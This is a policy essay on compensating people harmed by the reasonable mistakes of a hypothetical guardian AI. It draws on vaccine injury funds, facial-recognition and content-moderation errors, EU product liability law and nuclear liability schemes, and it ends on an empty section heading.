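Suppose the operating body offers the owner of the vaccine laboratory a choice between a fixed $75,000 within a month and an individual assessment that takes two years. The owner can easily prove the $280,000 for the samples and signed orders, and has an even chance of persuading the assessors about the $120,000 in lost sales to customers who had not yet ordered. The assessment is then worth $340,000 on average. If lawyers and accountants cost $40,000, the owner can expect to keep $300,000.

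The owner must also survive for two years. If the business has to borrow at 10 percent a year, $300,000 in two years is worth about $248,000 now. The owner should clearly refuse $75,000 but could reasonably accept $250,000. If the body paid the owner's legal fees and added interest at the same 10 percent, the assessment would be worth the full $340,000. These changes would make it harder for the body to profit from delay.

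The fixed offer of $75,000 is generous to a smaller laboratory that lost $30,000. If an assessment would cost the body $20,000, the fixed offer costs it $25,000 more than assessing the claim and paying the actual loss, and the owner gets the money almost immediately. The body might find this worthwhile for a few hundred laboratories but not for a hundred thousand.

A flat sum is seriously flawed for a guardian in particular because it is the same whether a closure lasts five days or 90, so the body saves nothing by sending inspectors early. A daily rate on the German model would fix this. At $2,500 a day, a five-day closure would cost the body $12,500 and a 90-day closure $225,000, so the body would have good reason to open the freezers in the first week. The rate could rise with the number of people the laboratory employs, and owners could still ask for an assessment if they had lost more.

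The employee is most at risk of choosing badly. With $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages, plus pain, the employee ought to refuse $75,000, but someone with unpaid hospital bills may take it anyway. The British scheme for quashed convictions addresses this by making an interim payment before the claimant has to choose. All 540 people who had asked for an interim payment by July 2026 had accepted it. If the body paid the employee's medical bills as they fell due, the employee could afford to wait for the rest.

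## Vaccine injury funds and payment without proof of fault

Even a well-made, correctly given vaccine can seriously injure a few of the millions of people who receive it. Many governments pay those people from a no-fault scheme, a fund that compensates a defined kind of harm without proof that anyone was careless. Such a scheme would suit a guardian AI's reasonable mistakes, which also hurt a few people in the course of protecting everyone. It would especially help the laboratory's injured employee, who would get nothing under the rule of full reparation if the guardian was right about the owner.

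### Why governments stopped asking who was at fault

Vaccinating a child also helps protect other people. If the vaccine injures the child, fairness suggests that the public should compensate the family, since others benefit from the vaccination. A lawsuit would seldom help because the manufacturer and the doctor usually did nothing wrong. Fairgrieve, Rizzi and colleagues (2023), in *No-Fault Compensation Schemes for COVID-19 Vaccines*, call this fairness argument widely accepted, but add that governments and existing schemes often failed the comparatively few victims.

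The US Congress also had a commercial reason to act. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy organization KFF, sensational television programmes in the late 1970s and 1980s frightened parents about childhood vaccines. Families sued, some makers left the market, and the rest raised their prices. Congress feared shortages, so in 1986 it protected makers from most lawsuits and created a fund that was supposed to pay injured people faster and require less proof.

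*Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* (Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues, 2020) found such schemes in 25 jurisdictions in 2018. Some rich countries had run them for decades by then. The review *Current situation of vaccine injury compensation program and a future perspective* reported none in Africa or South America.

### The American programme, step by step

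A claim under the US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program works like this:

1. **The tax.** The government collects $0.75 on each dose for every disease the vaccine prevents, as HRSA (2025), the health agency that administers the programme, explains. A dose against measles, mumps and rubella therefore costs $2.25 in tax. The money goes into a trust fund.
2. **The petition.** The injured person files a claim against the government, not the maker. One of eight special masters, court officers who work much like judges, decides it.
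3. **The table.** A government table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine, with a time limit for the first symptom. If the injury is on the table and began in time, the special master must presume that the vaccine caused it. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving that something else was the more likely cause.
4. **The harder route.** Someone with an unlisted injury must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. That takes a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.
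5. **The award.** The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings without an overall ceiling, but no more than $250,000 for pain. A death brings the estate $250,000. The fund normally pays the claimant's lawyer too, even if the claim fails.
6. **The choice.** The claimant can accept the award, or reject it and sue the maker. Anyone who has waited 240 days without a decision can also withdraw and sue.

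The right to sue is limited because the law generally bars claims for side effects that the maker could not have avoided, which are the injuries the fund exists to cover (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026).

The time limits in the table do much of the work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that among ten million vaccinated people, three a week would develop a nerve disorder anyway, and that the vaccine causes six more cases, all in the first week. Doctors cannot tell which cases the vaccine caused, but they can work out the odds for any one patient:

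chance that the vaccine caused it = extra cases ÷ (extra cases + ordinary cases)

With a one-week limit, the chance that a claimant is a real victim is 6 ÷ 9, or 67 percent, and the fund pays nine people to reach all six victims. With a four-week limit, there are 12 ordinary cases, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the fund pays 18 people. Without a presumption, a special master who knew only that a patient fell ill within four weeks would have to reject all 18, including the six real victims.

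### Half of claims succeed, or four in five

By 1 August 2026, the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and found 13,310 of them eligible for payment, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). It had paid about $5 billion to claimants and $650 million to lawyers. Petitions filed between 2006 and 2024 led to about two successful claims for every million doses.

The overall success rate of 50 percent understates a claimant's chances today, as 82 percent of claims decided since October 2024 have succeeded. The overall rate includes thousands of failed claims alleging that vaccines had caused autism. The programme investigated the theory, found no causal link, and dismissed most of those claims in 2011 and 2012.

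Part of the improvement comes from a change to the table. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries, which a badly given injection can cause. These injuries are usually milder, so the average award has fallen, from about $780,000 in fiscal year 1998 to about $142,000 in 2026.

Claims still take two to three years on average, although Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. More than 3,400 claims were pending in September 2025, about 425 for each special master. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a lawyer who had filed and withdrawn about 320 cases, many of them over Merck's Gardasil vaccine, so that clients could sue vaccine makers directly. A federal appeal court ruled in 2025 that people must at least file with the programme on time before they can sue.

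Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, wants to expand the table of vaccine injuries and has argued for including autism. He had not changed the table by May 2026. In October his department announced a clinic for vaccine injuries, a new monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better research could show which injuries belong on the table, but paying doctors for reports will produce many reports of illnesses that followed vaccination only by coincidence.

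### A fund that rarely pays

COVID-19 vaccines fall under a different American programme, which Congress created in 2005 for drugs and vaccines used in emergencies. People had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims by 1 June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Officials had decided 7,407 of them, found 109 eligible and paid 60.

The vaccines' good safety record accounts for only some of the refusals. Of the 7,298 people who were refused, 2,944 had not sent the medical records that officials wanted, and 2,633 had missed a one-year deadline. Another 264 claimed for products outside the programme or did not name one. The other 1,457 failed on the medical evidence. Even among people whose claims were decided on that evidence, only about 7 percent succeeded.

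The rules made claims likely to fail. No table listed injuries presumed to be caused by COVID-19 products, and claimants needed "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the harm. They got no hearing and no money for a lawyer, and could appeal only to the same department. They usually could not sue the maker instead.

Even successful claimants may receive little. The programme covers lost income, death benefits and medical bills that nobody else has paid, but not pain. HRSA's *Data as of April 1, 2025* (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to one person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. A few awards have been large, including one of $5.9 million, but KFF found that about three quarters of awards were under $10,000.

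Officials now decide claims faster, mainly by rejecting more of them. By June 2024 they had decided 3,483 claims of all kinds and found 92 eligible, according to GAO's *COVID-19*, a report by Congress's auditors. In the next two years they made about 4,500 more decisions and found only 57 more people eligible. A COVID-19 injury table might change this, and the health department planned to propose one in November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The table could reasonably include heart inflammation, a rare but real risk for young men.

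An operating body could easily copy this programme by mistake. It would have immunity from the start, and its founders could add a fund with a short deadline and heavy paperwork, then tell critics that victims had a remedy. Because the guardian would already hold records of who was in the laboratory and what happened there, the body should assemble most of each claim file itself.

### One formula for 92 countries

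COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, ran the closest thing to a global no-fault fund. Cullinan (2021) reported in *COVAX Planning Per-Dose Vaccine Levy To Fund Compensation Scheme* that without the fund, some of the world's poorest governments would have had to pay any legal claims. COVAX planned to finance it by charging 10 US cents a dose. Most national schemes use government money, but a levy is easier when many countries share a fund, according to the University of Oxford's *Multi-national Covid-19 NFCS* (2023).

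The fund covered 92 countries and territories, and a private American claims company, ESIS, administered it. It paid only for death and permanent injury. According to the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*, the vaccine had to be the most probable cause, and claimants had to choose between the fund and a lawsuit. A single formula set the payment:

payment = the country's economic output per person × 12 × harm factor

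The harm factor is 1 for a death. For an injury, it ranges from 0.1 for the loss of less than a tenth of normal function to 1.5 for the loss of three quarters or more. FDAnews calculated the payments for two countries in *WHO Compensation Program for COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects Launched*. In India, where output is $2,099.60 per person, a death would bring $25,195 and the worst injury $37,793. In Malawi, a death would bring $4,939 and the worst injury $7,408.

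*The COVAX No Fault Compensation Programme*, published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped lead COVAX, defends the formula as fair because it reflects the local cost of living. But the formula uses output per person, which measures roughly what people earn, not what things cost. Output per person was five times as high in India as in Malawi, but a wheelchair was not five times as expensive.

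Lost earnings are a better justification for paying less in poorer countries, since a family in Malawi that loses a wage usually loses a smaller one. But the formula pays the same for an Indian farm worker as for a banker in Mumbai. If income differences within a country don't matter, it is hard to see why differences between countries should matter so much. The fund also paid $100 for each day in hospital, for up to 60 days, in every country. So a patient in Malawi could get $6,000 for a long stay, more than a family there would get for a death.

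A more equal scheme might have been affordable. Ten cents a dose raises $100,000 per million doses. Before administrative costs, that would cover one payment of $100,000 if one person in a million qualified. Nobody knew in early 2021 how often the new vaccines would cause permanent harm, so caution made sense then. Once the risk was clearer, the fund could have used any surplus to raise the lowest payments. It is hard to say whether there was a surplus, because even the University of Oxford's researchers did not know whether the fund publishes figures on claims and payments.

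It is therefore defensible to pay people different amounts for lost earnings, ideally based on what each person earned, but not for pain or death. A guardian's operating body should pay people's actual lost earnings and medical costs, and add a sum for pain that is the same everywhere.

### New Zealand's broader bargain

New Zealand has applied the no-fault idea to nearly all accidents since 1974. People injured in a fall, a car crash or medical treatment can claim from a public fund, even if they are tourists. The fund pays for treatment, normally replaces 80 percent of lost earnings up to a ceiling, and pays a lump sum for serious permanent impairment. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies into the fund, and taxes cover people without a job.

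In return, people with a covered injury cannot sue for compensation. They can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but courts rarely award them. This arrangement avoids a lot of argument about who was careless, but a badly injured person with a strong case against a rich defendant may get less than a court elsewhere would award.

The hardest disputes are about what counts as an accident. A builder who loses a leg in a fall gets 80 percent of his wages, while one who loses a leg to diabetes must usually rely on ordinary welfare, although both have the same needs. The scheme covers mental harm only in limited cases, such as when it follows a physical injury.

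Under this system, the laboratory's employee could be compensated without anyone deciding whether the guardian was right to close the building. The owner would get nothing, since lost sales and a ruined reputation are not bodily injuries. But the ban on lawsuits would not cover those losses, so the owner could still sue if the operating body had no immunity. No-fault cover for injuries is thus fairly easy to add to a guardian's treaty, and other rules would govern the owner's claim.

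### Do people take less care when nobody is at fault?

Critics worry that makers who cannot be sued will take fewer precautions. The American vaccine tax does little to address this concern, because it doesn't rise with the number of injuries and so gives no one a reason to prevent them. From 2006 to 2024, a five-in-one childhood vaccine led to about 0.2 successful claims per million doses, and a tetanus-only vaccine led to about 36. Yet the five-in-one carries five times as much tax, because it prevents five diseases. Some of the difference in claims probably reflects shoulder injuries, which are the fault of the person giving the injection.

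But makers still have to satisfy regulators and keep customers. American doctors switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after Congress had already limited lawsuits. Some economists found that no-fault car insurance led to more fatal crashes, while others found no effect.

Deterrence matters more for a guardian, because the body operating it would have no competitors and perhaps no regulator. If a separate fund paid every claim, a careless closure would cost that body nothing. The body should pay part of each claim from its own budget, and cover the whole claim if an investigation later finds that the guardian broke its rules.

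### Low payments and missing answers

No-fault schemes can also become less generous over time. Congress has never linked the American programme's limits on payments for pain and death to inflation, so they have not risen since 1988, although prices have more than doubled. The programme isn't short of money. KFF reports that its trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and earned $169 million in interest that year, more than the $143 million paid to claimants. A treaty for a guardian could link its limits to inflation in one sentence.

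Victims may also want someone to say what went wrong. About 59 percent of the successful vaccine claims filed from 2006 to 2024 ended in settlements in which the government didn't accept that the vaccine had caused the injury. That may be a fair compromise for a sore shoulder, but it wouldn't help a laboratory owner whose neighbours still think the lab was storing plague. The operating body should pay first, so the victim doesn't have to wait, and then publish a finding on whether closing the lab was a mistake and whether the guardian followed its rules.

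### From arguing about fault to arguing about causes

The most serious objection to no-fault schemes is that people still argue about causation. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* cites a comparison of COVID-19 schemes in which Japan approved 74 percent of claims, France 27 percent, South Korea 26 percent, the United States 3 percent and Britain 2.6 percent. The vaccines were much the same everywhere. Some of the gap comes from deadlines and from Britain's requirement of severe disability, but countries also differ widely in how much proof of causation they require. South Korea broadened its scheme in 2025 after years of public argument about how much proof to require.

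Such disputes are expensive. In the 2025 fiscal year, the American vaccine programme spent about 45 cents on claimants' lawyers for every dollar it paid to claimants, even though claimants did not have to prove fault.

Claims over two vaccines suggest that a table prevents many of these arguments. From 2006 to 2024, about 86 percent of decided flu vaccine claims succeeded, compared with 25 percent of those over vaccines against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Flu claimants often have injuries listed on the table. Many HPV claimants alleged a blood circulation disorder that is not listed, and special masters found little evidence that the vaccine causes this disorder.

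But whoever controls the table can change how much the fund pays out. Adding autism without evidence could bankrupt the American fund. If 100,000 claims succeeded at the average 2025 award of about $138,000, they would cost $13.8 billion, about three times what the fund holds. A hostile government could also remove real injuries. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration published a rule that would have removed shoulder injuries, but the next administration cancelled it. The law slows such changes by requiring a review by outside experts and 180 days of public comment. A guardian's table needs similar protection, especially from the operating body, which would save money by shortening it.

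### A presumption table for a guardian's errors

Causation should be easier to judge for a guardian than for a vaccine, because a locked door is easier to see than a reaction inside someone's body. A short table could cover the most common kinds of harm:

| What the guardian did | Listed harm | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Entered, sealed or emptied an occupied building | Physical injury to anyone there | A doctor records it within 3 days |
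| Closed a building or cut its power | Spoiled samples, stock or animals | The owner reports it within 14 days of getting back in |
| Publicly named someone as a suspect | Loss of a job, bank account or regular customer | Within 90 days of the accusation |
| Froze an account | Late fees, eviction or cancelled insurance | During the freeze or within 30 days after it |

If a claim fits a row of the table, the tribunal would presume that the guardian's act caused the harm, unless the operating body proved that another cause was more likely. Bystanders could claim even if the block was justified. Suspects could claim once the body withdrew the block, under the same rules on proof of innocence that apply to their other losses.

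The 90-day limit for accusations follows from the same arithmetic as the vaccine example. Suppose 2 percent of people lose their jobs in any 90 days, and a public accusation causes another 28 percent of the accused to lose theirs in that time. The accusation then accounts for 93 percent of job losses among the accused. Over two years, about 16 percent would lose their jobs anyway, and the accusation's share falls to 64 percent. A longer limit would cover a few more people whose employers were slow to act, but it would also pay for many ordinary dismissals.

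Now suppose that police acting for the guardian hurry everyone out of the laboratory, and the employee falls on the stairs and breaks a hip. A hospital records the injury that afternoon, so the claim fits the first row. The body could argue that the employee had already broken the hip at home, but the guardian's cameras would probably show whether that was true. The claim doesn't depend on whether the guardian checked the register or what was in the freezers.

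To compare the schemes, suppose that the employee's $120,000 loss consists of $70,000 in medical costs and $50,000 in lost wages. The employee has no dependants, spends 20 days in hospital and permanently loses 15 percent of normal function. For the COVAX formula, suppose also that the country's GDP is $10,000 per person.

| Rules applied | Medical costs and lost wages | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| American vaccine programme | $120,000 | Up to $250,000 |
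| American countermeasures programme | About $103,000, less whatever insurance pays | Nothing |
| COVAX formula | $32,000 for the whole injury | Included |
| New Zealand | About $110,000 | A lump sum for permanent impairment |
| Proposed guardian table | $120,000 | A fixed sum, the same in every country |

The employee would find it harder to get compensation for panic attacks that began four months later, because the table does not list them. The three-part test for unlisted vaccine injuries would work reasonably well here. A psychiatrist could explain how a violent evacuation can cause such attacks, the medical notes could show how they developed, and four months is not an implausible delay. The employee might still lose if a divorce or a car crash in the meantime better explained the attacks.

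The treaty should also give the employee a remedy if the body takes too long to decide a claim. If the treaty made the body's immunity conditional on a hearing, as the Haiti case suggests it should, it could adopt the American deadline and let the employee sue after 240 days without a decision. The body would then have a strong reason to hire enough people to decide claims on time.

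## Who pays when an AI system makes the mistake

Mistakes by AI systems have already helped put innocent people in jail and shut down small businesses. Victims usually have to sue under laws written for human carelessness, and few have received any money. Several lawyers have proposed compensation funds for harm by AI, but most proposals focus on injuries and would not cover a business's losses when an AI wrongly blocks it.

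### A wrong match and five months in jail

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee for bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Facial recognition software had matched the photograph on the fraudster's fake ID to a picture of Lipps on social media. According to the legal complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps did not look like the woman in the banks' surveillance videos. She spent more than five months in jail, partly because she could not post a $100,000 bond. The charges were dropped on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee. By then she had lost her home, her car and other belongings.

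In September 2026 Lipps sued the city of Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million. She did not sue the company that made the software or the police in neighbouring West Fargo, whose investigator used it. She alleges that the detective asked for an arrest warrant without properly checking the lead, and that the city had not trained its officers to use such leads. American law encourages this kind of claim because a city is liable for violating someone's civil rights only if its own policy or practice caused the violation. A wrong match is not enough by itself, so the victim has to show that people should have known better.

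That may be possible here, because Fargo's police chief at the time admitted that his department had made mistakes. It would be much harder if the officers had checked everything and the match had still looked convincing. A guardian AI's reasonable mistakes would be hard to sue over for the same reason, and there would be even fewer people whom a victim could accuse of carelessness. Another lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), also names the sheriff whose office runs a facial recognition system for police across the state. If that claim succeeds, it will be easier for victims to sue whoever operates an AI as well as the officers who relied on it.

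Lipps has received nothing from the lawsuit so far. Fargo denies all her allegations and wants the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The city may also argue that it caused only part of her detention, since Tennessee held her for months over alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. The court would then have to decide how long she would have spent in jail without Fargo's warrant.

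Lipps has not received a clear statement of innocence either, although her lawyers asked the authorities to say specifically that she had no part in the fraud. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police chief apologized to the community but not to her. Such a statement requires no payment, but a defendant may fear that it will help the other side in court. A guardian's treaty could remove this fear by providing that a declaration of innocence is not an admission of liability. The vaccine laboratory's owner could then receive a declaration within days of the inspection, while the dispute over compensation continued.

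### Businesses that Meta banned by mistake

Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram is closer to what a guardian would do, because software can both judge people and shut them out. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta says its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers. Even if that is right, the number of victims could grow. Where human reviewers would make 1,000 errors, the models would make 870 on the same cases, but if cheap software led Meta to review 20 percent more cases, the models would make 1,044.

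*Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. They had nearly a million followers when Meta accused them of fraud and deception in March 2026. A week after she appealed, Meta told her it would delete everything and she could not ask for another review. Meta also deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta's employees, without success until the New York Times intervened. Meta replied that its older tools, not the new ones, had banned all the accounts the newspaper asked about.

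Most victims who win anything get their account back but no money. One Los Angeles business waited 155 days to regain its account, according to its owner's article *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026). A Brazilian court ordered Meta to restore a man's two Instagram accounts but refused him compensation for moral damage (*Justiça manda Facebook Brasil reativar perfis de usuário em São Luís*, Jornal Pequeno, 2026).

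Joe Thomas, who sells countertops in South Carolina, is suing Meta for $75,000. Meta disabled his company's pages after he let Meta's AI agent manage them, apparently because its moderation system misidentified the agent as a hacker. He says he lost at least $25,000 in work, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Carolina Man Sues Meta After Facebook Pages Were Disabled* (2026). The Blaze reported that a banned user named Crawford won $50,000, but by default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant fails to respond. His win is therefore weak evidence of how Thomas would do against a company that defends itself.

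Meta has strong defences in the United States. A federal law known as Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, and Meta's terms limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid it in the past year, whichever is greater. The Hansons have better options because they live in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and lets users take a dispute to an independent body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Users can also claim compensation if the platform broke the act. But a platform can follow the required procedure and still ban an innocent person, so the Hansons might win a proper review and get no money.

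Powerful victims get faster treatment. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his posts. Within five days, the electoral court threatened Meta with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day if it did not treat the candidates equally. Meta then told the court that a human would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, though prosecutors said that it still had not fully complied. The owner of a closed laboratory needs quick human review as much as a president does, and this case suggests that such review is possible when delay is expensive.

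### What European product law covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that it is likely, and the court can then presume it.

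The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and only people can claim, not companies:

- death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used it for work

A wrongful block is not one of the harms listed in the directive, which covers lost income only if it results from a listed harm. If a defective robot breaks a shopkeeper's arm, the maker owes the earnings lost while the arm heals. But the maker of a defective AI that locks the shop for the same number of weeks owes nothing under the directive, even if the shopkeeper loses the same amount.

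The vaccine laboratory's owner would therefore get nothing for the $300,000 in earnings or for the $100,000 in samples, which were for work. The injured employee could claim the $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages, while payment for pain would depend on national law. But the employee would have to show that the guardian was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The employee might be able to show this if the guardian had skipped the required check of the register, but probably not if it had made a reasonable mistake. The directive covers only products that someone supplies or uses commercially, so it might not cover a guardian that states built and ran for themselves.

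The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which could have helped with other kinds of loss. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* recounts that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 after widespread criticism. Even if enacted, the law would have done little for victims of a reasonable mistake, because their claims would still have depended on someone being at fault.

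### Proposals for an AI compensation fund

Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, but an AI may do something nobody could have foreseen. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) was among the first papers to propose a fund for victims whose claims are extremely hard or impossible to win through ordinary lawsuits. It suggests guarantee schemes modelled on financial regulation, where banks, for example, pay into funds that protect the customers of a bank that fails. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

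The fund could cover the laboratory owner's lost earnings, since eligibility depends on whether the courts can help, not on whether anyone was hurt. Deciding which claims qualify is difficult. If victims had to sue and lose first, they would spend years and a lot of money proving that they needed the fund. Without that requirement, companies might leave the fund to pay for harm that a court would have made them pay for.

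Tran's proposal covers a narrower group, people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where a government lets companies test new technology under supervision while relaxing some of the usual rules. Companies normally remain liable for harm in a sandbox, but a victim may struggle to prove fault when the regulator has suspended the rule the company would otherwise have broken. Tran wants governments to run a no-fault fund like those for vaccine injuries. A government that designs the tests, supervises them and promotes them for the public good has helped create the risk and should share the cost. This argument applies even more strongly to a guardian, because states would own it as well as supervise it.

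Companies may be careless if the government pays for their mistakes. Tran replies that preventing harm and compensating victims are separate aims, so a government can still penalize carelessness while a fund pays the victims. This is right, but it only works if the penalties exist, and sandboxes often suspend fines. Tran also calls the fund a form of innovation subsidy, which raises the question of why taxpayers should subsidize a profitable company's experiments.

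Tran concedes that liability has not clearly held back AI, whereas it drove some vaccine makers out of the American market. A companion paper, Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, leaves open whether the fund should replace lawsuits or supplement them, and how governments and industry should split the cost.

A 2024 proposal would create an EU-wide compensation fund. The companies that provide high-risk AI systems would pay into it, or their distributors if the provider was outside the EU. People with physical or psychological injuries could claim, as could close relatives of someone who died. Claimants would not have to show that the AI was defective. One official would decide simple claims and a panel of three would decide difficult ones, using a list of injuries to save time. The fund might then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

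This proposal leaves damage to property and purely financial losses to the ordinary courts, partly because disputes over them would slow the fund down. If it had covered Fargo, Lipps might have received the cost of treating her panic attacks, but nothing for her home or car. The laboratory's employee could claim the $120,000, while the owner would get nothing. This limit may be reasonable for self-driving cars, whose worst mistakes injure people, but it doesn't suit a guardian, because most of its victims would lose money, work or their reputation without being injured.

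### What a guardian's mistakes might cost in a year

Suppose a guardian AI blocks people 10 million times a year, in ways that range from refusing an order for chemicals to sealing a building, and 2 percent of these blocks are mistaken. Paying $5,000 to each victim of these 200,000 mistakes would cost $1 billion. Paying another $500,000 to each of the worst-hit 1 percent, or 2,000 people, would cost another $1 billion. The total of $2 billion is about 25 cents for each person on Earth.

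The total depends heavily on how often the guardian is wrong and how many victims claim:

| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 10% of victims claim | 50% claim | All claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $50 million | $250 million | $500 million |
| 2% | $200 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

A low compensation bill could mean that the guardian is accurate or that its victims don't know they can claim. If the guardian is mistaken 10 percent of the time and one victim in ten claims, the bill is the same as if it were mistaken 2 percent of the time and half its victims claimed, but it has wronged five times as many people.

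The table is also based on the unrealistic assumption that everyone is equally likely to claim. Someone who lost half a million dollars will usually try harder to get compensation than someone who lost a week's work. If all 2,000 of the worst-hit victims claim but only 10 percent of the others do, the bill is about $1.1 billion, more than half of the full amount, although 89 percent of victims receive nothing. Paying small claims automatically would nearly double the bill, but leaving those people unpaid is a poor way to save money.

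The claims office can also make costly mistakes. If it paid $5,000 each to 1 percent of the 9.8 million people whom the guardian correctly blocked, compensation would cost another $490 million. That is a good reason to check claims, but not to make every claimant prove their innocence.

Any plan for financing compensation has to cover years that are much worse than average. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20 percent for one month, that month alone would cost about $1.7 billion, and the year's total would rise to $3.5 billion.

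### How nuclear liability works

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Serious accidents are rare but can harm a great many people, and the designer, the builder and the operator of a plant could all blame each other. The Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage deals with this by making one party responsible:

1. Victims claim from the plant's operator and do not have to prove that it was careless.
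2. They generally cannot sue anyone else, such as the company that supplied the reactor.
3. The operator must have insurance or other financial security, and its country may limit how much it owes.
4. If the operator's cover falls short, its country must provide public money up to that limit.

A later treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, adds a shared international fund. Countries with more nuclear capacity generally contribute more to it.

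This system would help a guardian's victims by letting them claim compensation without first working out who was at fault. The laboratory's owner may not know whether the trouble came from the guardian's design, an out-of-date register or the police who sealed the door. Under the nuclear model, the owner would send one claim to the operating body, which could then argue with the other parties about who should reimburse it.

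The limit on compensation is the weak part of the model. Japan's law does not cap what a nuclear operator owes, but before the 2011 Fukushima disaster it required the plant's owner, Tepco, to have cover of only 120 billion yen. Tepco has since paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, using money from a government-backed fund. If the law had limited compensation to the required cover, victims would have received about 1 percent of that. A guardian's treaty could limit what the operating body pays from its own budget, since a bankrupt body could not protect anyone, but states should pay the rest of every award.

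### Choosing who pays for a guardian

The operating body should receive every claim, but it would have little money of its own, so the harder choice is where the $2 billion should come from.

A developer that had to pay for every mistake would have a strong reason to build an accurate guardian. But if it paid for mistaken blocks and not for the attacks that the guardian missed, it would also have a reason to build one that blocks too little. The developer would presumably charge states for taking on the risk, so they would pay anyway. A developer that hid a flaw or carelessly failed to fix one should still reimburse the operating body.

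Member states have a good reason to fund compensation through taxes, because everyone the guardian protects benefits from its caution. If each state paid a fixed share of a $2 billion annual total, a country with a 5 percent share would owe $100 million a year. These payments would have to be compulsory, because the voluntary fund for Haiti's cholera victims raised little. States sometimes fall behind even on compulsory dues, as they do at the UN, so the treaty could require them to deposit a year's share in advance.

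A levy on computing power could fund the compensation. An international fund for oil spills works in a similar way, collecting money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tons of oil by sea in a year, whether or not their own oil spills. If companies spent $1 trillion a year on computing for AI, a levy of 0.2 percent would raise the whole $2 billion. This would be fair if the guardian spent most of its time stopping dangerous AI projects, but much less fair if it mostly looked for engineered plagues. Unlike Iraq's oil levy, which charged the country that had done the wrong, the levy would then make a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays pay for mistakes that have nothing to do with the hospital.

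Insurance could spread the cost of a bad year over several years, and an insurer might demand improvements before providing cover. But insurers set prices based on past losses, and a new guardian would have none. They also rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time, whereas one flaw could make a guardian wrong about every vaccine laboratory in the world. Insurers might cover the part of a year's costs between $2 billion and $4 billion, but probably not an unlimited amount.

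**The AI itself.** In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. A guardian with its own bank account could pay victims immediately, but someone would have to fund the account unless the guardian earned the money. A machine that can freeze anyone's assets should not run a business, because it would be policing its own competitors and customers.

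A sensible arrangement would combine several of these. The operating body could pay 10 percent of each award from its running budget, and the member states could pay the rest. In an ordinary year the body would pay $200 million and the states $1.8 billion, of which a country with a 5 percent share would owe $90 million. In the year with the faulty update, the body would pay $350 million. If it could not afford that, the states would have to lend it the difference so that victims would not have to wait.

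### Would paying make the operating body careful?

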